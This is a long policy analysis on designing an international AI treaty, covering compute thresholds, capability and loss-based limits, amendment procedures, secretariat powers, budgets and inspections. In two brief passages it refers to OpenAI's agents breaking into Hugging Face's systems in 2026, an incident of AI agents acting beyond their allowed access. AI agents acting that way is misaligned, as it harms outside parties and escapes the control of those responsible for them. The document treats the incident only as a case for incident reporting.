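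There are two reasons for caution in applying this to AI. Mitchell (1993), in *Intentional Oil Pollution*, also describes how leadership on the issue passed from the United Kingdom to the United States, which had far more power and a much stronger preference for protecting the environment. Better rules may have needed a powerful sponsor before anyone could adopt them. Tankers also have to enter foreign ports to earn money, where they can be inspected, while a data centre can operate for years in a country that admits no inspectors.

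Still, the comparison helps distinguish the two AI proposals. A duty not to develop a system of "unacceptable risk" resembles the discharge limit, because outsiders rarely see the events that determine whether it has been breached. The MIRI draft's limit of 16 chips outside monitored facilities is closer to the equipment rule, since chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, sell, house and power. Scher and colleagues also want to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, which might make some violations difficult to commit.

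In the MIRI draft, the ban on certain research would be much harder to verify than the limit on chips. Researchers can work on a better algorithm with a laptop and a few colleagues, and the proposed checks include interviews and whistleblowers.

### Sorting AI duties by what outsiders can see

The table applies the same test to four duties that negotiators are likely to consider, with the easiest to observe at the top.

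| Duty | What an outsider can see | What a developer or state could hide | Wording that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Whether a regulator exists, who holds a licence, and whether an unlicensed model is on sale | A model that only the developer's staff use | Require a licence to operate more than a set number of chips, not only to sell a model |
| Limits on training compute | Large sites, chip purchases and electricity use | What the chips were calculating, or a large run split into smaller ones | Count all related runs together, and keep large clusters in registered facilities |
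| Testing before deployment | Whether a dated report existed before release | Weak tests, or results that the developer left out | List the tests in an annex, let the regulator choose the tester, and treat internal use as deployment |
| Incident reporting | Incidents that harm someone outside the company | Almost everything that happens on the company's own systems | List the events, set a deadline in hours, and make cloud providers report too |

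How easily a duty can be checked depends on its wording as well as its subject. If a treaty required parties to "ensure appropriate testing of advanced models", a government could comply on paper by publishing guidance. The treaty could instead require each party to prohibit the release of any model above the threshold until its regulator had held the results of the listed tests for 30 days. An outsider could then check compliance by comparing the date the regulator received the results with the model's release date. This wording would still not ensure that the tests were good enough, so the annex that lists them needs regular review.

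Incident reporting is the hardest of the four duties to check. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, Hugging Face was in a position to notice. A similar failure inside OpenAI's own network might not have been visible to anyone outside the company. If a country files no reports, the treaty body cannot tell from that alone whether its developers are very safe or are not reporting their incidents.

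Drafters could adapt some of these duties from existing laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), companies under California's law design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies have powers to verify their claims. A convention could require every party to give a regulator similar powers. It would be easy to check whether a party had done so, since anyone can read a statute. Companies in different countries would still follow different safety practices, so this duty suits an early stage better than a limit on the most dangerous models.

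### What happens to a limit on training compute

Training compute is an attractive trigger for treaty duties because a developer can estimate it before a run begins. But the compute needed for a given level of capability keeps falling as algorithms and data improve, so each year developers can train more capable models without reaching a fixed threshold.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the speed of this change. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI. They then related capability (*C*) to training compute (*F*):

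*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how strongly capability rises with compute, and *b* reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. Across three families of Meta's Llama models, *k* averaged 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for the same capability therefore fell each year by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or roughly six.

Negotiators might choose a limit of 10²⁶ operations because they worry about what a model of that size can do today. At the central estimate, developers could reach the same capability with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. The limit would have to halve about every four and a half months to keep covering models with that capability. Over the 27 months that the high-seas biodiversity agreement took to meet its conditions for entry into force, a fixed limit would become about 56 times too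 high.

The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because the three Llama families give different answers:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (Llama 2) | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times (central estimate) | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 20 times (Llama 3.1) | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ |

The full range is from no gain to a factor of 50. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure, and they lacked the data to test whether efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large models. A drafter can be fairly confident that the limit will become outdated, but not about how soon.

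Newer evidence suggests that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations is already too high. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so he has access to figures that outsiders can only estimate. California's 2025 law uses the same threshold to define a frontier model. A treaty that copied it would miss most of the models a leading developer released in 2026.

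It would cover others, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Our World in Data, a research publisher, cites a compute estimate of about 9.4 × 10²⁶ for that model, the highest in a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. About half of the notable models in that database have no compute figure, and many of these are the newest leading models. A treaty body could not rely on public estimates, so the convention would have to make developers report their compute to a regulator.

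On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called Kaplan's figures very bad news for treaties that depend on monitoring compute, because smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner than the treaties' designers expected. One reply pointed out that the strongest Claude models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and that the important question is how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. The correction is fair, but nobody knows the answer to that question, so drafters still have no safe threshold to use.

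The same trend could weaken the much lower limits in MIRI's draft. If efficiency improved sixfold in the year after its publication, a run of 10²⁴ operations could now match one that took 6 × 10²⁴ in late 2025, more than were used to train either DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B. Scher and colleagues expect something like this, which is one reason they want to restrict algorithmic research as well as the size of training runs.

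The draft's limit on unmonitored chips would also weaken. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running at 40% of that speed, 16 of them would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so they are of little use for a prohibited run. But they would need only about 18 days to reach 10²², where the draft begins to require approval. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, after four years the same 16 chips could train a model equivalent to one that takes 10²⁶ operations today in under five months. Extending the trend that far is speculative, but it suggests that hardware limits would delay the problem without permanently solving it.

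Drafters also have to define which compute counts toward a model's total. A developer can train a model in several stages, use a larger model to produce its training data, or return to an old model and continue training it. Ho and colleagues excluded models that learned from other models' outputs, because compute spent elsewhere may account for much of their ability. A treaty should instead include that compute in the total. Otherwise a company could stay under the limit by dividing one project into several.

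### Measuring capability instead

A capability threshold, a limit based on what a model can do, would cover a model even if its developer found a much more efficient way to train it. The threshold's main disadvantage is that a regulator can test a model only once at least part of it exists, so it works well as a condition for release but less well as a way to stop a dangerous training run.

Ho and colleagues' scale reduces each model's test results to a single number, but they point out that models have different strengths. Claude models, for example, did better than the scale predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. A model with an ordinary overall score could likewise be unusually good at designing pathogens, so a treaty on weaponisation would need separate thresholds for the relevant abilities.

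Tests can also become too easy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, could work on tasks for "at least" 16 hours, according to the evaluation group METR. That was near the top of what METR could measure without writing new tasks. If a treaty set its threshold above what existing tests can measure, nobody could establish that a model had crossed it.

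Some negotiators might prefer an emergency clause that applies when AI progress suddenly speeds up. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether their method could detect such a change. It usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which nothing had changed. They recommend using such a signal to prompt further investigation. A treaty could let the signal trigger a meeting, but it should not automatically trigger a ban.

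A newer idea is to measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers call the size of its errors "pretraining loss", and more capable models generally have a lower loss. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree not to cross common limits, based on loss and other measurements, until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan responded by sharing Anthropic's own figures. He called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can help forecast how strong a model will be, but warned that a limit based on it has drawbacks.

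Loss does not measure the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their losses were roughly the same, but they scored 127 and 149 for capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would have treated them the same. It would also encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which it would not cover.

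Companies could also manipulate the number. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z", which would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. They still consider a limit on loss harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because the limit at least involves a concrete measurement.

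Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose regulating how companies divide their computing power. Each company would log its workloads and disclose the share of computing power used for research on new capabilities. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20% when the company slows down. This approach covers reinforcement learning and experiments on algorithms, which a limit on single training runs can miss. But somebody has to decide which research counts as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen also say their basic method would not withstand companies that were determined to cheat, though they think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

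A convention should use more than one measure, since each misses something different. It could require a developer to notify its regulator when a planned run exceeds a compute limit or when a model passes any listed capability test during training, whichever comes first. The compute limit gives warning before the run starts. The capability tests catch a developer who has found a method that needs less compute, provided that the treaty requires testing at regular points.

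### Changing the rules without a new ratification

All of these numbers will need revision. States usually change a treaty by amendment, which binds only those that ratify it. This is far too slow for a threshold that might have to halve twice in a year. Two older fields have faster methods.

Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone, parties can use an adjustment to tighten the timetable for a chemical the protocol already controls, but they need an amendment to add a new one. They must try to reach consensus on an adjustment. If they fail, a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting can adopt it, as long as that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the other countries present and voting. The adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the depositary notifies the parties. In 2007 the parties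 used an adjustment to speed up the phase-out of HCFCs, a group of ozone-damaging refrigerants.

Shipping treaties use tacit acceptance, which treats silence as consent. Under SOLAS, the main convention on safety at sea, governments adopt a technical amendment and set a period for objections, usually two years and never less than one. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months after that period ends, for every party that has not objected. The previous version of the convention required two-thirds of the parties to explicitly accept each amendment, and several amendments from the 1960s and early 1970s never entered into force.

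| Method | What it can change | What happens to a state that disagrees | Growth in the gap at sixfold efficiency, before the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment with ratification | Anything | It is not bound unless it ratifies | About 36 times if ratification takes two years |
| Tacit acceptance (SOLAS) | Technical annexes | It can object and stay out | About 15 times at the minimum of 18 months |
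| Adjustment (Montreal Protocol) | Limits on chemicals already covered | It is bound, unless it leaves the treaty | About 2.4 times in six months |

Adjustments suit a compute limit better than tacit acceptance, under which a state with a large AI industry could object to a lower threshold and become the obvious place to train the models that other states had restricted. Tacit acceptance would be adequate for reporting forms and test methods, where one state's refusal does less damage.

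The usual objection is that both methods weaken national consent. A parliament ratifies one set of duties, and officials at an international meeting later replace it with another that the parliament never approved. Under tacit acceptance, a government can become bound because a ministry missed the deadline to object. This matters more for AI than for lifeboat rules, since a lower threshold could affect a country's most valuable companies and perhaps its security.

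Courts may share the concern. In 2006 a US appeals court held that decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, were not law that American courts could enforce. The judges reasoned that treating them as law would raise serious constitutional questions about giving legislative power to an international body. The case concerned decisions under the protocol and not formal adjustments, but an American administration would hear the same argument about an AI convention.

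Defenders of these methods reply that states consent to the procedure when they join and can leave if they regret it. This reply is more convincing if the original treaty sets narrow limits. The treaty could let the conference move the compute threshold only within a stated range and forbid it to add new duties. It could also require the majority to include states that host most of the world's AI computing power, much as SOLAS gives weight to large merchant fleets. This would protect the states with the most to lose, but it would give the United States, and possibly China, something close to a veto. MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, gives a few states even more control. It requires only a small number of states to approve a change so that the council can act quickly, which leaves the other parties with less say than under either older model.

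The parties could also ratify the change in advance by writing a schedule into the treaty. For example, the limit could start at 10²⁶ and automatically fall to a quarter of its level each year, unless the conference voted for a different figure. After two years it would be about 6.3 × 10²⁴. If efficiency had improved sixfold a year, that limit would be a little over twice as high as it should be, while a fixed limit would be 36 times as high. Every parliament would have seen the schedule before voting, but not how many developers the falling limit would eventually cover. A government might discover within a few years that it had agreed to license its universities and small companies as well as its largest laboratories.

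## Setting up the secretariat: powers, staff and money

If a treaty lowers its limit on training compute every year, staff have to collect figures from regulators, work out whether the limit still covers the intended models, circulate a proposal before the conference meets and count the votes. This is routine office work under treaties on slow-moving subjects, but in an AI treaty it would help determine whether the rules kept up with the technology.

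AI diplomacy has relied heavily on summits, each with a new main host: Britain in 2023, South Korea in 2024, France in 2025 and India in 2026. Each host chose its own themes, and its organisers went back to other work afterwards. When some companies failed to publish the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul, no international official was responsible for following up. A permanent staff could have kept a public list of the promises, sent reminders and told the next summit which companies had not replied.

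### Six levels of power

Governments can give a secretariat very different amounts of authority. The table runs from the least intrusive work to the most.

| Level | What the staff do | What states have to give them |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Arrange meetings, and keep documents and a list of each party's commitments | Yearly dues and a contact official |
| Reports | Collect national reports and publish them | Reports on a common form, by a deadline |
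| Help | Train regulators, draft model laws, and pay for delegates from poorer states to attend | Extra money from richer states, and honesty about weaknesses |
| Comparison | Check reports against one another and against outside data, and draft decisions | Permission to name a state whose report is missing or does not add up |
| Alarm | Call an urgent meeting without waiting for a state to ask | Acceptance that an official can put an embarrassing event on the agenda |
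| Verification | Demand records, test models and visit sites | Access, national laws that make companies cooperate, legal immunity for staff, and rules on secrets |

The first three levels are seldom controversial. The fourth looks clerical but gives the staff some influence, because negotiators usually amend the draft they are given rather than write their own. It can also put pressure on individual states. Under the Montreal Protocol, if the Ozone Secretariat notices a possible breach while preparing its reports, it can ask the party to explain. If the party does not resolve the matter, the secretariat can refer it to a committee of other parties.

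Under the International Health Regulations, the head of the World Health Organization can declare an international emergency even if the country with the outbreak disagrees. A similar power would have been useful when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The UN panel later analysed the break-in, but it had no authority to call governments together. An AI secretariat with that authority could have summoned regulators within days to ask whether other developers were running similar tests.

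A treaty could grant some of these powers from the start and add others later. Verification is the hardest to add, as the history of the Biological Weapons Convention shows.

### Four secretariats

Four existing secretariats cover most of this range. Staff numbers are approximate, and the budgets come from different years.

| Secretariat | Staff | Money | Highest level of power |
|---|---|---|---|
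| Implementation Support Unit, Biological Weapons Convention (Geneva) | 4 | About $1.4 million a year around 2020, including meetings | Reports, and a little help |
| Ozone Secretariat (Nairobi) | 20 | About $6 million a year | Comparison |
| UN climate secretariat (Bonn) | 450 | €81.5 million in core funds for 2026–27, plus voluntary money | Comparison, through reviews by outside experts |
| Technical Secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, or OPCW (The Hague) | 500 | €85.1 million in 2024 | Verification |

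The OPCW figure is its regular budget (OPCW 2024). The philosopher Toby Ord made the figure for the Biological Weapons Convention well known in *The Precipice* (2020) by pointing out that an average McDonald's restaurant has a larger budget.

A secretariat's size is a poor guide to its authority. The climate secretariat has more than twenty times the staff of the Ozone Secretariat, largely because it runs large conferences and handles reports on every part of national economies. The Ozone Secretariat needs only about 20 people because the Montreal Protocol covers a limited list of chemicals and panels of outside scientists and engineers do the technical assessments. Its small budget excludes the separate fund that pays developing countries to switch to safer chemicals, for which governments agreed $965 million for 2024–26.

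States have given the biological unit very little, which limits what it can do. According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's institute for disarmament research, the parties meet for three days a year, when they deal with the budget and consider the unit's annual report. The unit collects voluntary declarations about laboratories and vaccine plants and passes them on to the parties, but it has no mandate to judge whether they are true. Only about half of the parties submit a declaration in a typical year.

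Even the unit's work on assistance depends on outside money. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, reports that several African parties wanted help carrying out the convention at home, and that the unit looked for donors to pay for it. The convention also obliges parties to cooperate on peaceful uses of biology. But *BWC Article X* (2025) explains that, without a protocol or institutional support, each party decides for itself what this duty covers and what counts as compliance.

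The gap between this unit and the OPCW is clearest when one state accuses another. In 2022 Russia alleged that the United States was supporting weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories, which the United States denied. The unit's staff could arrange the consultative meeting Russia requested, but they could not visit the laboratories or assess the evidence, and the parties did not agree on a conclusion. The OPCW has inspectors, a laboratory and a legal right to enter declared chemical sites, though India (2025) complained that the organisation planned only 210 industrial inspections for 2026, compared with 241 a year until recently.

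The biological convention has had some value even without a strong secretariat. CBW Events (2026), which publishes reports on the convention's meetings, concedes that the convention lacks an institutional structure and formal verification, but argues that it has played a major part in preventing the wide spread of biological weapons that many people feared. The strong moral objection to using disease as a weapon may explain much of this, and no comparable taboo exists against training a more capable AI model.

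### The inspectorate that biology did not get

The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force in 1975 without inspectors. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the Soviet Union had run a large weapons programme in violation of it. Governments asked experts to study ways to verify compliance, and in 1995 they began negotiating a protocol.

By spring 2001 the chairman of the talks, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare certain facilities, such as those for biological defence, high-security research and vaccine production. A new organisation would have sent staff to visit some of them and investigated suspected breaches.

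The United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and said that further changes to the text could not fix it. American officials argued that inspections would not catch cheats, because a state can make a biological weapon in a small, ordinary-looking laboratory with equipment that has many legitimate uses. Their other main argument was that visits would expose the secrets of drug companies and of America's own defences against biological attack. Several developing countries wanted looser controls on exports of dangerous materials, and the officials also feared that the protocol would weaken those controls.

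Supporters replied that the protocol did not have to catch every cheat, because declarations and visits would have made a secret programme harder to run and given investigators somewhere to start. This was a reasonable defence, but answering either of the two arguments against the draft would have strengthened the other. Other states would learn more from more intrusive visits, but companies would also have more to worry about.

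No other government was willing to go ahead without the United States. At a review conference that December, the American delegation proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the meeting adjourned for a year. The parties agreed to create the support unit in 2006, with three staff, and added a fourth post in 2022.

They also set up a working group in 2022 to consider strengthening the convention, including through verification, and are still discussing whether to replace the protocol 25 years after it failed. The group's ninth and second-last session ended on 21 August 2026 with only a brief procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group's main report had reached a seventh revision by the following week. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) says the finished version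 will go to the next review conference, or to an earlier special conference, which will decide on any further action.

For inspectors, AI resembles chemistry in some ways and biology in others. An inspectorate could count the chips in large data centres, but it would struggle to find research on algorithms, just as it would a small weapons laboratory. Industry support also matters. American chemical companies helped negotiators design the chemical inspections and took part in trials, whereas drug companies were much warier of the biological protocol. Negotiators on AI could run trial inspections at a few willing companies before they finish the text.

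### Whether secretariats change outcomes

Political scientists long treated secretariats as clerks for governments. *Managers of Global Change* (2009), edited by Frank Biermann and Bernd Siebenhüner, tested this view with case studies of nine international environmental bureaucracies and found that their staff have influence in three ways. They change what governments know by selecting and presenting evidence, shape negotiations by suggesting compromises and drafting texts, and affect what happens inside countries by training officials and supporting projects.

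The nine bodies differed greatly in influence. The type of problem and the quality of the staff and their leaders explained more of the difference than formal powers or budgets did. The Ozone Secretariat was small, but diplomats trusted it, and it worked on a problem with affordable solutions. Governments controlled the climate secretariat much more tightly because its subject affected their whole economies, and its staff avoided anything that might look like taking sides.

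Sikina Jinnah's *Post-Treaty Politics* (2014) helps explain when this control loosens. She studied how secretariats handle subjects that fall under more than one treaty, such as biodiversity and climate change. She found that secretariats have the most influence when governments do not yet hold firm preferences and when the staff's unusual knowledge or contacts make the secretariat hard to replace.

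If these findings carry over to AI, a secretariat would probably have little influence on a limit that would make American or Chinese companies lose their lead, since those governments would have firm views and their own experts. It could have much more influence on incident forms, shared tests and advice to new regulators. But both books study environmental bodies and rely heavily on interviews and documents, which makes it hard to tell whether a secretariat persuaded governments or wrote down what the most powerful of them already wanted.

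Governments also worry about the secretariat's influence, because its unelected staff might expand their own role. This often happens when the regular budget is tight and staff turn to donors, who pay for the projects they like. A treaty can limit this by requiring the conference to approve each new task and letting tasks lapse unless the parties renew them.

Powerful states can also interfere with the staff. In April 2002 the OPCW's member states removed its first director-general, José Bustani, after a campaign by the United States. American officials accused him of mismanagement. He believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent his inspectors there while the United States was considering war. An international administrative tribunal ruled in 2003 that his dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not return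 to the job. An AI treaty could give the head of its secretariat a single fixed term, state the grounds for dismissal and require an independent finding before any vote to remove them.

Companies could influence a secretariat by funding it, lending it staff, or hiring its officials later. The UN panel's support office already faces the funding risk. A ban on company donations is easy to write, but it is much harder to keep the prospect of a company job from influencing a testing specialist. A required waiting period before joining a regulated company would help.

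The last objection is that the world has enough AI bodies. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that covered more than a hundred institutions. A new secretariat that ran its own scientific reviews and wrote its own definitions would waste money and let governments choose between differing answers. It could instead take its science from the UN panel and its definitions from the OECD. No international body yet tracks binding duties on frontier developers, since no treaty has created any.

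### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has a treaty, a council and a secretariat but seems to place no limits on AI. China's premier proposed it in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that President Xi Jinping launched in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

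Eight more countries signed at the end of July, among them Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists these first 37 members. (SESEC is a European project that follows Chinese policy on standards.)

| Region, as SESEC groups them | Members | Examples |
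|---|---|---|
| Asia | 16 | China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia, Kazakhstan |
| Africa | 13 | South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia, Algeria |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5 | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela |
| Europe | 3 | Serbia, Belarus, Georgia |

The list does not include the United States, any EU country, Britain, Japan, India or Singapore. Singapore's foreign minister later asked the UN to explore a convention. By November the Chinese government counted 38 founding members.

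Magliveras (2026), an international lawyer at the University of the Aegean, goes through the agreement article by article. The agreement covers only civilian AI. WAICO is supposed to match countries that need AI with suppliers, help them build skills, coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards, and encourage open-source development. Any state can apply to join, but the Council must approve the application. The members sit on the Council, which makes the decisions, and the Secretariat carries them out.

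The Council tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of all members. With 38 members, 26 could hold a meeting and 18 votes would be enough even if nobody abstained. The agreement enters into force after three ratifications. Magliveras worries that WAICO could then start work with three members, two of which could hold a meeting, and that a single vote could carry a decision. That would happen only if the other member abstained, but three ratifications are still a weak basis for a world organisation.

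It was not yet in force in early November 2026. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first country to do so and would keep working to get the organisation running (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). At least two more ratifications were therefore still to come.

WAICO's members will owe yearly contributions based on the Universal Postal Union's contribution classes. The top class pays 100 times as much as the lowest, whereas the largest payer to the UN's regular budget pays 22,000 times as much as the smallest. The Council can also take a country's level of development into account. WAICO may accept money from companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's aims, and it can earn revenue from joint projects.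 A member can leave with a year's notice but still has to pay what it owes.

The obligations Magliveras describes concern WAICO itself. None requires a member to license a developer, test a model, report an incident or stop a training run, so for now a country could meet them all and leave its AI companies unregulated. He suggests that WAICO could eventually produce binding rules without a new treaty, but he cites no article that lets the Council impose duties about AI on a member that objects.

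This fits WAICO's purpose. Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compared it with fourteen other instruments and institutions before the signing. They concluded that its proposed design was unusual because it combined membership open to any state, no test of political values and an agenda built around development. In their view, attracting so many members means accepting minimal common standards. They also gave it one point out of five for organisational machinery, since it then lacked a charter, a secretariat, a budget and voting rules. The July agreement has supplied most of these on paper but adds no duty to make AI safer.

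WAICO may still affect how countries use AI. A government that trains its officials in Shanghai and buys systems through WAICO's platform could end up following Chinese technical standards without any legal duty to do so. SESEC raises this possibility and notes that most members have limited technology of their own. WAICO's Secretariat appears to have two of the six levels of power, the first (records) and the third (help). A convention on frontier models would mainly need the other four, so it could coexist with WAICO as long as governments did not treat membership of one as a reason to ignore the other.

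### What forty people would cost

A secretariat of 40 would have ten times the staff of the biological unit and less than a tenth of the OPCW's. It could collect and compare reports, help regulators, call meetings and coordinate tests that others carry out, but it could not run regular inspections around the world.

The pay figures below come from recent vacancies. The OPCW's *Inspector (P-3)* offers an estimated $8,727 a month for an experienced specialist, and another OPCW vacancy offers $6,942 a month for a more junior professional. Neither figure includes all of the employer's costs. The other prices are assumptions that readers can easily change.

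| Item | Basis | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 15 junior professionals | $6,942 a month each | $1.25 million |
| 20 experienced specialists | $8,727 a month each | $2.09 million |
| 5 senior managers | $12,500 a month each | $0.75 million |
| Pensions, insurance, relocation and schooling | 40% of pay | $1.64 million |
| Meetings, interpretation and translation | One conference and several smaller meetings | $1.5 million |
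| Travel, including delegates from poorer states | Fixed sum | $1.0 million |
| Outside experts | 20 people for 30 days each, at $1,000 a day | $0.6 million |
| Computing for tests, and secure systems | Fixed sum | $3.0 million |
| Offices and equipment | $15,000 per employee | $0.6 million |
| Administrative charge | 13%, the UN's usual rate for trust funds | $1.62 million |
| **Total** | | **$14.05 million** |

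This works out at about $350,000 per employee. The OPCW spends about €170,000, but it can spread fixed costs over far more people and does not need to rent AI chips. The estimate for activities may be low. The AI budget has $3.7 million for everything apart from staff, computing and the administrative charge, while the FCTC Secretariat, which serves the tobacco convention, proposed $9.2 million for activities in 2026–27, or $4.6 million a year.

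The UN divides its regular budget among its members by a scale of assessments based mainly on national income, with a maximum share of 22% and a minimum of 0.001%. The table applies the 2025–27 scale to the AI secretariat. The last two columns show what each state would pay if the remaining members covered the whole gap, assuming every other UN member had joined.

| Payer | Share on the UN scale | Everyone joins | United States stays out | United States and China stay out |
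|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | $3.09 million | – | – |
| China | 20.004% | $2.81 million | $3.60 million | – |
| Japan | 6.930% | $0.97 million | $1.25 million | $1.68 million |
| Germany | 5.692% | $0.80 million | $1.03 million | $1.38 million |
| United Kingdom | 3.991% | $0.56 million | $0.72 million | $0.97 million |
| A state on the minimum | 0.001% | $140 | $180 | $242 |

Without the United States, the secretariat would be $3.09 million short. Either the other members could each pay 28% more, or the secretariat could cut spending. That cut would eliminate nearly all of its computing budget and most of its ability to test models. If China stayed out too, the gap would be $5.90 million, and the remaining members would have to pay 72% more.

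These sums are small for rich governments. In the worst case shown, Germany would pay an extra $580,000 a year. Cost is therefore a weak reason for refusing to start without the United States, the largest payer, though there are much better reasons to want it inside a treaty on frontier AI. The political effect of its absence could be worse than the financial one. If only the United States stayed out, China would supply more than a quarter of the budget, and other members might suspect it of having matching influence over appointments.

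A private donor could fill the gap, as Bloomberg Philanthropies offered to do in January 2025 for the American share of the climate secretariat's budget. This would be riskier for AI, because many potential donors made their money in technology. Governments could also divide costs by how much AI computing power each country hosts, much as the UN's shipping agency bases dues largely on the size of merchant fleets. The countries with the most to regulate would then pay the most, but the budget would depend even more on the United States.

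Members that do join may still pay late. The OPCW (2025) recognised in its decision on the 2026–27 budget that late payments harm its operations. A reserve equal to three months' spending, or about $3.5 million, would let an AI secretariat keep paying its staff while it waited for contributions. The reserve would also cover the loss of the American share for a little over a year.

### Hiring experts and keeping secrets

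An experienced specialist on the OPCW's pay scale would earn about $105,000 a year. Leading AI companies offer strong researchers several times that, and often far more. Pay is only part of the difficulty in recruiting. The OPCW's *Director, Verification (D-2) (Re-opened)* shows that it reopened its search for a head of verification in 2026. Organisations readvertise posts for many reasons, but an AI secretariat should expect some senior jobs to stay empty for months.

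The secretariat would probably do better to borrow most of its technical expertise. National AI safety and security institutes could lend staff for a year or two, and the secretariat could keep a list of academics and independent testers paid by the day. In its most important cases, the OPCW sends samples to at least two approved laboratories, which analyse them separately. For sensitive findings, an AI secretariat could likewise ask institutes in two countries to run the same tests on a model and compare the results. It would still need a small permanent team with enough expertise to choose the tests and recognise poor work.

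Borrowed experts can have conflicts of interest. A tester on loan from a government may report back to it, and one who used to work for a developer may still own its shares. The secretariat should pay such people itself while they work for it, make them declare their financial interests and keep them from working on their former employers' models. The OPCW generally limits its own professional staff to seven years so that nobody makes a career there. A similar limit would do less harm in AI than in chemistry because technical knowledge of AI dates quickly, but the organisation would keep losing people who remembered how past disputes ended.

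Companies will cooperate only if they trust the staff with their secrets. An annex to the chemical convention requires the OPCW to classify sensitive information, restrict it to staff who need it, and have employees sign secrecy agreements. A separate commission can settle disputes between a member state and the organisation about leaks. During some inspections, the host can cover equipment or shut down computers unrelated to the inspectors' questions, as long as it tries to answer those questions another way. A state can also reject individual inspectors in advance.

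The secretariat should never hold a model's weights, because anyone who copies them has the whole product. This rule is stricter than chemical inspection needs, since an inspector who sees a production process cannot take the factory away. The secretariat's testers could work on the developer's own computers, under supervision, or send test questions through a restricted connection. The secretariat would keep the questions, the answers and a log of who had access. This arrangement would protect the company but also let it connect the testers to a tamer version of the model, so they would need a technical way to confirm which version they were testing.

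The right to reject inspectors could cause just as much difficulty. The United States would be unlikely to let a Chinese specialist examine an unreleased American model, and China would probably refuse American specialists in return. Most testing teams would have to come from other countries, where fewer people have worked on frontier systems. Their training should begin before the treaty enters into force. Otherwise, the secretariat would have the legal right to examine models but hardly any inspectors whom both powers would admit.

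## Detecting breaches and responding to them

Suppose both powers will admit an AI secretariat's inspectors, and the secretariat notices that one party's data centres use far more electricity than its reported training runs can explain. Somebody may have hidden a large run, left a site off a form or used the chips for weather forecasting. The response depends on who may ask questions, who may send inspectors and who can block the inspection.

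Treaties deal with suspected breaches through some or all of the steps below, and their order can vary.

| Step | Who decides | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report: a party admits a problem | The party's own government | The same government, by staying silent |
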